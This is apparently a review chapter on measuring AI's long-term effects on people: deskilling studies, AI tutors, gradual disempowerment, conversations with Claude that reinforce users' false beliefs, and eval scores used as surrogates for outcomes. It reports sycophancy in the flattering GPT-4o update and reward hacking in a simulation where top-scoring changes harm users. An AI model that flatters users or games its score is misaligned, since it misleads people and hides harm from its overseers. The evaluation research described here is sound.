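The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could reach that number by copying answers. In all, the exclusions removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment selected people by a test they took before receiving any help, and the gap in correct answers was 6 percentage points, compared with 17 in the first.

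The second experiment is the most trustworthy of the three. Its control group also had a sidebar, which showed solutions they had already seen, and both groups lost their sidebars at the same moment, so a sudden change of screen can't explain the difference. The result supports a small loss in unaided performance (d = 0.20) but leaves the loss of persistence on fractions uncertain.

Most of the loss occurred among the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. People who had the assistant but didn't use it solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, since not using an assistant is unlikely to improve someone's skill with fractions. The same could be true of those who asked for hints.

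Lack of practice is a simpler explanation than damage to the mind. The control group had just worked through 11 problems unaided, and many in the AI group had not. Liu and colleagues accept that their results show at least that AI use displaced practice. They also suggest that quick answers change people's idea of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. The experiments can't separate these explanations, and they don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

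### Doctors after AI-assisted colonoscopy

People in these experiments were mostly learning or practising something for a few minutes. The evidence on experts who stop using a skill they already have comes from hospitals. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the video.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The doctors then used AI in some examinations but not in others. The researchers compared only the examinations done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after (Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. If the AI caused this drop, the doctors missed an adenoma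 they would have found three months earlier in about one in 17 unaided examinations.

This was an observational study, and other changes could account for the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that people with over 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, although they might have changed their habits. Zhou adds that the patients before and after differed, that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and that it is unclear whether chance alone decided who was examined without AI. The decline remained after a statistical adjustment for recorded differences, but the adjustment can't correct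 for unrecorded ones.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skills this way. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since looked for the effect in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, and not found it. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

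| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI period were 0.93 times the odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies below that range. Taken at face value, the interval rules out a loss that large in Norway, but the two studies counted different growths, and neither randomized the order of the phases.

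Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. The AI also didn't help the experienced Norwegians, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Ordinary learning could have hidden a loss among the inexperienced doctors, because the final phase came on average 17 months after the first. A trial that randomly gave some doctors AI and tested everyone without it at regular intervals could distinguish between these explanations.

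Denton and colleagues cite a longer study that followed cancer specialists for a year and linked early productivity gains to a gradual decline in expertise. Such studies are closer to the timescale of a career than hour-long experiments are, but it is harder to isolate the cause in them.

### Tutors that hold back the answer

An assistant's design can determine whether it helps or harms learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two versions of GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. One worked like an ordinary chatbot, while the other followed instructions from teachers and gave hints instead of solutions.

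During practice, students with the ordinary version scored 48% higher than those with no AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as them. Someone who looked only at the practice results would have recommended both versions, even though the ordinary one lowered exam scores and the tutor did not raise them.

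Other AI tutors have improved learning. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 194 Harvard physics students to take one lesson with an AI tutor at home and another in a class built around group exercises. The median student learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. The researchers had written the lessons and given the tutor correct step-by-step solutions, and they tested students right after two short lessons. The study is good evidence that AI can teach, but not that students will learn by using a general chatbot for homework.

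In *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues gave human tutors, rather than pupils, an AI assistant that suggested questions and explanations while they taught. In a randomised trial with some 1,800 schoolchildren, 66% of pupils whose tutors had the assistant mastered their lesson topics, compared with 62% of the others. The gain was about nine percentage points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors. Experiments therefore support the claim that people tend to learn less when the assistant does the part of the work they would have learned from, which is narrower than the claim that AI erodes skills.

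### A fair lending rule that leaves people worse off

Some long-run harms come from a rule applied to many people, and testing each decision won't reveal them. Lydia Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple case in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. A bank lends to two groups and knows each applicant's probability of repaying, ρ. Borrowers who repay gain 75 points on their credit score, and borrowers who default lose 150. The expected change for one borrower is

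75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

This is positive only if ρ is above two thirds. A loan to someone less likely than that to repay lowers their expected score and their chance of borrowing later.

Suppose the bank earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default, so that it profits only when ρ is above 0.8. In the larger group, 70% of applicants have a ρ of 0.9 and get loans. The smaller group has 100 applicants of three kinds:

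- 20 with ρ = 0.9, who gain 52.5 points on average from a loan
- 20 with ρ = 0.7, who gain 7.5 points
- 60 with ρ = 0.4, who lose 60 points

Without regulation, the bank approves only the first 20. A regulator then requires equal approval rates, a common fairness criterion. If the larger group is ten times as big, the bank can comply most cheaply by leaving that group's rate unchanged and raising the smaller group's to 70%.

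| Approval rate in the smaller group | Average change in its credit scores |
|---|---|
| 20% (most profitable) | +10.5 |
| 40% | +12.0 |
| 70% (equal to the larger group) | −6.0 |

At 70% the bank also lends to 30 people with ρ = 0.4, of whom 18 can be expected to default. The rule meets the fairness criterion in every round of lending, so the bank would get full marks on a benchmark that checked approval rates. Yet the group the rule was meant to protect ends up with lower scores than if the bank had pursued profit alone.

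The numbers for the applicants are invented, but Liu, Dean and colleagues proved a general result. Equal approval rates can help a group, help it less than the bank's profitable rule would, or harm it, depending on how its members' repayment chances are distributed. The same is true of equal approval rates among those who would repay. The table also shows a favourable case, in which a moderate rise to 40% does more good than the bank's rule.

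The proof covers one round of lending and assumes that the bank knows ρ exactly. If the bank underestimates how reliably the smaller group repays, higher approval rates become more attractive. The proof also treats the credit score as the outcome that matters, but a family might value a loan that helped it through an illness even if the family later defaulted. The model shows that we can't infer a rule's effect on people from whether it satisfies a criterion at the moment of decision. Given these limits, it doesn't show that fairness rules usually backfire.

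### How good advice could drain shared knowledge

In the lending model, the people who receive bad loans are worse off themselves. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe a harm that can arise even though every individual is acting sensibly and getting better advice than before. Their economic model works as follows:

1. A good decision requires general knowledge, which a community shares, and specific knowledge of one's own situation. Each is worth more when the other is plentiful. A doctor needs both medical science and the patient's history.
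2. People acquire specific knowledge through effort. The same effort adds a little to general knowledge, for instance when the doctor reports an unusual case.
3. People weigh the effort against their own benefit and ignore what it adds to the common stock.
4. AI gives advice tailored to the individual's situation, so effort brings less extra benefit and people make less of it.
5. General knowledge goes out of date unless people renew it. With less effort, the stock shrinks.
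6. A smaller stock makes effort less rewarding still, which reduces it further.

In the model, general knowledge eventually disappears if people cut back their effort readily enough and the AI is more accurate than some threshold, even though the personalised advice remains good.

A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows the tipping point. Let K be general knowledge, from 0 to 1, and let a be the chance that the AI judges someone's situation correctly. People choose the effort

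e = K(1 − a) / 2

which is also their chance of judging the situation correctly when the AI fails. A decision succeeds with probability

Q = K × [1 − (1 − a)(1 − e)]

Each year the stock loses a tenth of its value and gains 0.4e, up to the maximum of 1. Without AI, effort is 0.5, the stock stays full, and half of all decisions succeed. A moderately accurate AI (a = 0.4) lowers effort to 0.3, which is still enough to maintain the stock, and permanently raises the success rate to 58%. A more accurate AI (a = 0.7) lowers effort to 0.15, and the stock then shrinks by 4% a year.

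| Year with the more accurate AI | General knowledge K | Decisions that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.66 | 49% |
| 20 | 0.44 | 32% |

Any test in the first year would favour the more accurate AI, but after a decade people do slightly worse with it than they would have with no AI. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar find the same pattern in their full model, where welfare can peak at an intermediate level of accuracy. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help, because more of each person's effort then adds to shared knowledge.

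This conclusion comes from a model and depends on its assumptions. The model assumes that only human effort renews general knowledge, so the collapse need not follow if AI systems make and share discoveries of their own. Publicly funded research also continues for reasons other than the researcher's private benefit, and people may use the time that AI saves to learn something else.

Observational evidence supports one of the steps. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers publicly answer one another's questions, fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. This suggests that people contribute less when they can ask a machine, but it doesn't show that programmers as a whole know less. Denton and colleagues describe the wider effect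 on shared knowledge as speculation by researchers.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry from knowledge to power. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system rebels or suddenly becomes much more capable.

1. **Institutions serve people partly because they need them.** Voting and consumer choice give people explicit control. But governments also depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies depend on workers and customers.
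2. **AI will replace people in most of these roles.** Firms and states that keep slower or more expensive humans will lose to competitors that don't.
3. **Institutions that need people less will serve them less.** A state that draws its revenue from automated industry has less reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy or content.
4. **Losses in one area spread to others.** Wealth from AI can buy political influence, for example, and AI-made culture can make the change seem acceptable.
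5. **The loss may be irreversible.** By the time people object, they may no longer have the strikes, votes or skills with which to reverse it.

The argument is theoretical, supported mainly by historical comparison. States with large oil revenues rely less on taxes, and many are less responsive to their citizens. Norway is an exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, so strong institutions may be able to survive when a state becomes less economically dependent on its citizens, although Norway still needed its citizens to run the country.

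Critics of the third premise point out that many societies already look after people whose labour they don't need, such as pensioners. Defenders can answer that pensioners vote, have working relatives, and live in states whose police and armies consist of people. Each of these sources of leverage might disappear if the second premise is true.

Another objection is that if everyone had an aligned AI assistant, one that faithfully pursued their interests, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise against it. Shares in automated companies could also replace wages as a source of income and control. This seems to me the most serious difficulty for the argument, but faithful assistants don't by themselves remove the competition in the second premise. A company director whose assistant explains the danger perfectly may still automate because a rival will if they don't.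 It is an open question whether such assistants would make collective agreements easier to reach.

There is little evidence on either side. Liu and colleagues, whose participants struggled with fractions after losing their AI assistant, overstate their results when they present them as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment. A six-point drop after ten minutes of help bears on one small part of that argument, people's ability to manage alone, but not on whether governments will stop needing them. Tests of individual models can't show whether gradual disempowerment will happen either, because it could happen even if every model did exactly what its user asked.

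### Judgement handed over in real conversations

Whether individual users are already giving up judgement is easier to study. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had AI classifiers examine about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, without people reading them. They looked for three ways in which a conversation might lead users away from their own judgement. Severe cases were rare:

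| What the conversation might distort | Example | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a user's theory of persecution | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | Claude declares a user's partner toxic | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | Claude writes a message to the partner, which the user sends unchanged | About 1 in 6,000 |

Milder forms appeared in roughly one conversation in 50 to 70. At the first severe rate, about one in 1,300, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 such cases daily. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in technical ones.

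These figures measure only the potential for harm, because the classifiers usually couldn't see what users did afterwards. Someone who asks for a complete script may only need help with the wording. The study is observational, so it can't show that Claude weakened anyone's judgement. People in a crisis, for example, may be more likely both to hand over decisions and to make poor ones. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't tell whether the model, the users or the topics had changed.

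Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more positively than other conversations. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted on Claude's value judgements or sent messages it had drafted, and some of these users wrote that they regretted it. But ratings stayed high when users had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the replies that had misled people most successfully.

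## When a short-term measure can stand in for a long-term outcome

Developers can't wait ten years before releasing a chatbot to see how it affects people's skills or friendships. They need a measure that is available within days or weeks and predicts the later result, which statisticians call a surrogate. Patients may take years to relapse or die, so medical researchers have used surrogates for decades, sometimes making mistakes with serious consequences.

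### Heart drugs that suppressed a warning sign

Some survivors of a heart attack have frequent irregular heartbeats, which put them at greater risk of sudden death. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, but nobody knew whether suppressing them saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. Its investigators recruited 2,309 patients, gave them the drugs, and used heart recordings to confirm that a drug suppressed the irregular beats in 75% of them. They then randomly assigned these patients to take either that drug or a placebo.

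After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). That is 7.7% against 3.0%, or about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Each of these patients had already responded to a drug by the measure doctors were using, so the drugs would have passed a test that recorded only heartbeats.

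CAST covered a narrow group of patients, and the review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied the trial's result to other heart conditions without direct evidence. A surrogate may work for one group of patients and fail for another.

### What a surrogate has to capture

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A surrogate must capture any relationship between the treatment and the true outcome, so that

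P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

Here Y is the outcome, S the surrogate and T the treatment. If we know a patient's heartbeat record, learning whether the patient took the drug should not change our estimate of the risk of death. Heartbeats almost certainly failed this test in CAST. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, a sign of danger, and still raised deaths, so they must have done harm that did not show up in the heartbeat count.

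In a simple linear model, a treatment's total effect on the outcome is

a × b + c

where a is its effect on the surrogate, b is the effect of the surrogate on the outcome, and c is everything the treatment does by other routes. Suppose that suppressing irregular beats had by itself prevented one death per 100 patients. CAST found 4.6 more deaths per 100, so the drugs would have had to cause 5.6 by other routes. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, describe this situation as the surrogate paradox: the treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate improves the outcome, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. A chatbot that gives pupils clear solutions could have the same effect on their learning.

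### Good forecasts for patients, poor forecasts for treatments

Most claims for a surrogate rest on weaker evidence than Prentice required: patients who do well on the surrogate also do well later. Buyse and colleagues call this individual-level surrogacy. Someone choosing between treatments needs trial-level surrogacy, which means that treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the outcome. Checking this takes many trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. The trial-level R² measures how strong the relationship is. It is the share of the variation in treatment effects on the outcome that is explained by treatment effects on the surrogate.

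| Surrogate and outcome | Trials | Patients | Trial-level R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer: no tumour found at surgery, for survival without relapse | 12 | 11,955 | 0.03 |
| HER2-positive breast cancer: survival without relapse, for overall survival | 8 | 21,480 | 0.85 |
| Advanced bowel cancer: time without progression, for survival (earlier trials) | 10 | 1,744 | 0.98 |
| The same for bowel cancer (later trials) | 22 | 16,762 | 0.46 |

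In the first row, patients with no tumour left at surgery had less than half the later risk of the others (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Yet a drug's effect on the number of such patients barely predicted its effect on relapse. With only twelve trials, the true R² could be as high as 0.25, but even that would be a weak association.

The two findings are compatible because patients with milder disease tend to do better on both measures, whatever drug they take. Doctors also react to the surrogate. If they give stronger treatment to patients who still have a tumour, that treatment may make up for the weaker drug and remove the difference in later outcomes.

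Relapse was a good surrogate in the second row, and using it saves years of waiting. About six years pass before a fifth of these patients have relapsed or died, and about 13 before a fifth have died. The bowel cancer figures show that such a relation can weaken over time. As more treatments became available for patients whose cancer had progressed, progression predicted death less well, although nobody had changed how they measured progression.

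### From drug trials to software changes

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI products. Each change to a product, such as a new prompt or a different model, corresponds to a drug trial, with one effect on a test score and another on what happens to users. The paper's running example is a customer-support agent. A grader model scores whether the agent's replies to sample tickets resolve them correctly, and the outcome is the share of real customers whose problem stays solved for seven days without human help.

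Developers usually validate such a score by checking that the grader agrees with people, which is worth doing but only tests its judgment of single replies. A new version might answer more questions correctly but at twice the length, so that many customers give up reading. The grader would be right about every reply and the score would rise, but fewer problems would get solved. It also isn't enough for the score to rank different models in the same order as human judges, because the developer wants to know the effect of the next change to one product.

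Schultzberg proves that even meeting Prentice's criterion does not guarantee that a higher score means a better outcome. In his example, every change raises the score by one or two points, and within each change the score fully accounts for the outcome, so the criterion always holds. But a higher score helps users in half of the changes and harms them in the other half, so the chance of harm is 50% whether the score rises by one point or two. He also constructs a reverse case where the criterion always fails but the gain in score equals the gain in outcome.

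The evidence therefore has to come from many past changes. If one earlier change raised the score by three points and increased resolved tickets by 0.3, a developer can't tell whether a three-point gain usually brings that increase or whether this result was luck. A few hundred past changes, each with both measurements, would show how widely the results vary.

### What a three-point gain is worth

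With such a record, a developer can decide whether to ship a change on its score alone, reject it, or send it to an A/B test on real users. The rule depends on the chance that the change does no good or does harm:

P(outcome effect ≤ 0 | score gain x) = Φ(−m / s)

Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. The expected outcome effect is m, and s is the uncertainty that remains around it:

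m = μ_Y + C(x − μ_S) / A

s² = V_Y − C² / A

μ_S and μ_Y are the average effects of past changes on the score and the outcome, and V_S and V_Y are the variances of those effects. C is their covariance, which equals √(R² × V_S × V_Y) when the two move in the same direction. A is V_S plus the squared standard error of the new score.

For the support agent, Schultzberg assumes average effects of 0.5 points on the score and 0.05 on the outcome, variances of 4 and 0.09, an R² of 0.6 and a standard error of one point. For a score gain of three points,

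A = 4 + 1 = 5

C = √(0.6 × 4 × 0.09) ≈ 0.465

m = 0.05 + 0.465 × 2.5 / 5 ≈ 0.282

s = √(0.09 − 0.216 / 5) ≈ 0.216

Φ(−0.282 / 0.216) ≈ 0.096

The developer can expect the share of tickets resolved to rise by about 0.28 percentage points, but there is a nearly 10% chance that the change is useless or harmful. The score would have to rise by about 3.8 points to reduce that chance to 5%.

If the developer accepts a 10% risk in either direction, most changes still need an A/B test:

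| R² between score and outcome effects | Gain needed to ship | Shipped on score alone | Rejected on score alone | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 3% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 14% | 6% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27% | 16% | 57% |

Even with an R² of 0.9, which few medical surrogates reach, the score is enough to settle fewer than half of the decisions. The rule also treats a slightly worse service and a disaster as the same mistake. A 10% risk may be tolerable for support tickets, but a safety decision would need a limit on how bad the outcome could be. The bell curve is least reliable for such extreme outcomes.

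### Noisy records and mixed ones

Data from past launches can make a good score look useless because both the score and the outcome are measured on finite samples. In the support example, the sampling noise would reduce the observed R² from 0.6 to 0.24. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known sampling variance. The correction works well on average, but a developer needs a long record of past changes to rely on it. In simulations, the fitted rule exceeded its promised 5% error rate for 20% of developers with 100 past changes and 6% of those with 400.

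Records can also make a useless score look predictive. Suppose a company's prompt edits all have low scores and poor outcomes, while its model replacements all have high scores and good outcomes. Even if the score predicts nothing within either group, pooling the groups can produce an R² of 0.81, because the score distinguishes replacements from edits. Schultzberg regards the usual comparison of benchmarks across very different models as the extreme case of this mistake. A benchmark that separates weak models from strong ones may still not help predict whether the next revision will improve the outcome.

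He tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Across 183 headline changes, R² was 0.023 after correction. The rule required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so it would have sent every change to an A/B test. The measurements were fairly precise, so noise was not the main problem.

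This demonstrates well that the rule prevents shipping when a score has no predictive value. It is weak evidence about scores in general, since Schultzberg deliberately chose a rating that was not meant to track clicks. A headline that reveals its point may even serve readers better while attracting fewer of them.

### Judges that prefer one version

A grader that makes the same errors on the old and new versions does limited damage. If it recognises 90% of good replies and 95% of bad ones, it shrinks every true gain by 15% and leaves the sign alone. Trouble starts when its accuracy differs between versions. Suppose the share of good replies really rises from 63% to 65%, but the grader recognises only 87% of good replies in the new version's style:

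old version: 0.90 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0.37 = 58.55%

new version: 0.87 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 58.30%

A real gain of two points appears as a loss of a quarter of a point. A bias of the same size in the new version's favour would show a gain of about 1.9 points when there was no real gain. Larger samples would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias. Schultzberg cites evidence that language models favour their own writing, so the risk is practical. Developers can detect such a bias by having people label replies from both versions, but checking only the old version would miss it.

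### A week's outcome is also a surrogate

The support agent's outcome covers seven days, and a customer who stays silent that long may have given up. For a general chatbot, the gap between early and later results is much greater. People's first reactions can mislead, as they did in OpenAI's A/B test of its flattering GPT-4o update. A developer who uses a score to predict an A/B test's result, and then treats that result as evidence of lasting benefit, is relying on two surrogates in a row.

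Suppose the score, the week's outcome and later welfare form a simple linear chain, in which the score is related to later welfare only through the week's outcome. If R² is 0.6 at each step, then each correlation is √0.6, or about 0.775, and

R² from score to later welfare = 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

A third step of the same strength would lower R² to 0.22. If effects on later welfare had the same average and spread as effects on ticket resolution, the chance that the three-point gain brings no benefit or does harm would now be 18% instead of 10%. These figures are optimistic where the second relation is unknown. R² also doesn't show direction, so 0.36 could mean that higher scores go with lower welfare.

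The chain may be too pessimistic in other cases. Honest replies might annoy people for a week but help them over a year, in ways the week's ratings don't measure. A score for honesty would then predict later welfare better than the A/B test does.

### Combining several early signs

A single early measure can miss too much of a treatment's long-term effect, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several. Researchers use an experiment to estimate how the treatment changes the early measures, and data on another group of people, followed for longer, to estimate how those measures relate to the final outcome.

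1. In the second group, the researcher estimates how well each early measure predicts the final outcome.
2. The researcher uses these estimates to predict the final outcome for everybody in the experiment. The prediction is the surrogate index.
3. The difference in the average index between treated and untreated people is the estimated long-term effect.

With a linear model, the estimated long-term effect is a weighted sum of the short-term effects. For example, smaller classes might raise mathematics scores by four points and reading scores by two. If each mathematics point predicted a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the graduation rate, and each reading point a rise of 0.25, the estimated effect on graduation would be 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 2.5 percentage points.

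Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. The Riverside experiment had 5,445 participants. The researchers used data on another 13,725 people in three other places to estimate how early employment relates to later employment. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The estimates below use only the first part of the Riverside record.

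| Months of data | Assuming the early effect lasts | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 36 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With a year and a half of data, the index was close to the nine-year result, while the simple projection was nearly twice as high because the programme's effect faded. With only three months of data, the index was also badly wrong, so a good method can't correct for measures taken too early.

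The index gives the right answer under three assumptions. Treatment assignment must be random, or as good as random after adjusting for people's characteristics. The early measures together must meet Prentice's criterion. The relation between the early measures and the final outcome must also be the same in both groups, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. They prove that the two sets of data can't jointly test these assumptions. They could check their result only because somebody had followed the Riverside participants for all nine years. They propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that later researchers can use them without waiting.

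No such library exists for chatbots. Researchers could already record early changes in loneliness, unaided skill and reliance on advice, but they lack a large group with the same measurements and known results several years later. Comparability would also be doubtful, since a relation between early changes and later results estimated among users of a 2024 chatbot may not hold for users of an agent that handles their correspondence.

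### Google's advertising experiments

In Google's research on search advertising, long experiments corrected a misleading short-term measure. Showing more ads raises revenue at first. But the additional ads are worse on average, and people who keep seeing poor ads look at them less, click less and return less often (*Focus on the Long-term*, blog post, 2022). An ordinary A/B test ends before most of this happens.

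In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang call the change in habits "ads blindness". They measured it by comparing people who had seen a given level of advertising for a long time with people who had only just begun to see it. Both groups get the same treatment during the comparison, so a lower click rate in the long-exposed group reflects what they have learned. They then used such measurements to predict long-term effects. According to the 2022 post, Google cut advertising on mobile devices by 50% as a result, giving up short-term revenue to earn more later.

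*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) concludes that a short-term effect doesn't always predict the long-term one. Google was able to discover this because it could repeat similar experiments on a product with a huge number of users, and because clicks are easy to count months later. Facebook has kept some users out of its experimental changes for years, and Collis used this group in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* to study how ads affect welfare.

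Revenue and user welfare are different things, but they happened to move together in this case because users disliked the poor ads and eventually reacted to them. A flattering chatbot could keep its users for years while making them less satisfied with their friends, and flattery would then score well even in a long experiment if it measured only retention.

### What alignment benchmarks can offer today

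Alignment benchmarks hardly meet the conditions for trial-level surrogacy. The closest thing to a record of past changes is OpenAI's comparison of forecast and actual misbehaviour, which covers three launches and 20 kinds of behaviour. That gives three pairs of forecast and actual results for each kind, whereas Schultzberg's example assumes 200 pairs. OpenAI's comparison also counts bad replies rather than measuring effects on people. Grader checks, such as the one for the flattery benchmark, measure agreement with human labels but do not compare the grader's accuracy before and after a model change.

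Raman and colleagues argue that benchmark data alone can't establish whether a stand-in measure follows the real outcome in healthcare, and that doing so takes either earlier research or a new trial. They suggest publishing a "BenchmarkCard" with each benchmark, listing its assumptions about how the model will be used. For the medical test in Bean and colleagues' trial, the card would record that the test treats the model's output as the final decision. A hospital or app developer could then see that this assumption fails when patients decide for themselves, although the card would not measure how much the results differ in that case.

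In the Turkish school experiment, the tutor version of GPT-4 produced a larger practice gain and a better exam result than the ordinary version, so the two measures were positively related. But a developer who shipped any version that improved practice would also have shipped the ordinary one, which lowered exam scores. Two versions are too few to establish a general relation, but they illustrate why Schultzberg's rule requires a minimum gain instead of accepting any improvement.

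A defender of benchmarks could object that some scores need no such record, because the behaviour they count is almost the harm itself. If a model stops giving out usable instructions for a weapon, there are few ways the change could make attacks more likely, so the unknown part c in the formula a × b + c is probably small. I find this persuasive for narrow refusals, and the medical evidence offers some support, since relapse is much closer to death than the state of a tumour at surgery. The argument is much weaker for flattery or helpfulness, whose effects depend on what people do afterwards. A plausible mechanism can also mislead. Doctors had good reason to think that suppressing irregular heartbeats would save lives, but some drugs that suppressed them increased deaths.

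Drug regulators sometimes accept a short-term measure provisionally. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the disappearance of a breast tumour as grounds for accelerated approval, but requires evidence of long-term benefit before full approval. Buyse and colleagues consider this clinically defensible, even though trial-level evidence for the surrogate is lacking.

### When developers optimise the score

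Any surrogate becomes less reliable once people try to raise it. The mildest problem is that the change with the best score probably owes some of its gain to luck. If the support agent's developer tried 100 changes and kept the one with the best score, that change would appear to gain about 6.1 points. Roughly 1.1 of these would be measurement error, so the true gain in score would be about five points. In Schultzberg's original model, such a change would still raise resolution by about 0.57 points on average.

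A worse problem arises when the search finds changes that raise the score in a different way from earlier ones. Athey and colleagues give the example of an online shop that judges advertisements by clicks. As long as the advertisements are informative, people who click are interested and often buy. Clickbait raises clicks without raising interest in the product, so the earlier relation between clicks and purchases no longer holds. Measuring time on the website as well would reduce the error, since clickbait is less likely to improve both. Using several tests likewise makes it harder to train pupils or models for any one of them.

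This can happen without anyone cheating. Training a model on a score reinforces whatever raises the score, including habits that the grader wrongly counts as quality. A company that keeps only the updates that improve retention will gradually accumulate features that keep people using the product, whether or not those people benefit.

Schultzberg simulated a break of this kind, which he calls reward hacking. The support agent's outcome improves as before up to a true score gain of two points, but each additional point lowers it by 0.08 resolved tickets per hundred. A five-point gain, which used to bring 0.57 more resolved tickets per hundred, now leads to slightly fewer than making no change. The changes with the highest scores are now the most dangerous, even though they are the ones shipped with the most confidence under the rule.

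The developer would probably not notice if the relation between scores and outcomes broke down for high-scoring changes. Once a rule ships those changes without an A/B test, nobody measures their outcomes. The remaining tests cover only changes with moderate scores, where the old relation mostly holds. In the simulation, 31% of the shipped changes were useless or harmful, or about six in each round of 150 candidates, against a promised limit of 10%. A monitor of the remaining A/B tests detected the breakdown in only 1.7% of runs.

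Random audits worked much better. When the developer also ran an A/B test on 40% of the changes that the rule would have shipped without a test, a monitor detected the break in 96% of runs, typically after three or four rounds. Auditing this often gives up part of the saving that made the score attractive, though the tests can run while the release goes ahead. The audits also detect only harm that appears in the A/B test's own outcome, so a change that improves the first week but damages the following year would pass.

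## How evaluations could follow people and systems over time

Finding harm that takes a year to develop requires following the same users for about that long. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what a single session leaves out with the example of someone who mentions depressive thoughts to a chatbot ten times. The person may just be curious about the subject if all ten mentions come in one conversation, but mentions spread over ten weekly conversations may be signs of an illness. The amount of text is about the same in both cases, so only the dates distinguish them.

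### What the record has to contain

An evaluation that follows people over time needs at least:

- measurements from before people start to use the system
- a comparison with similar people who use another version or no AI
- repeated measurements on dates that the researchers fix in advance
- tests of what people can do without AI
- separate results for groups such as beginners and experts
- a log of the system's own changes, including new models, instructions, memory and tools

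*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) adds that researchers should distinguish the system's behaviour, people's use of it, and outcomes for people. A chatbot repeatedly endorsing a user's views is an example of behaviour. If the user asks for advice more often, that is a change in use, which may be good or bad. An outcome would be something like lower satisfaction with friends. Researchers should say beforehand which changes they would count as harmful.

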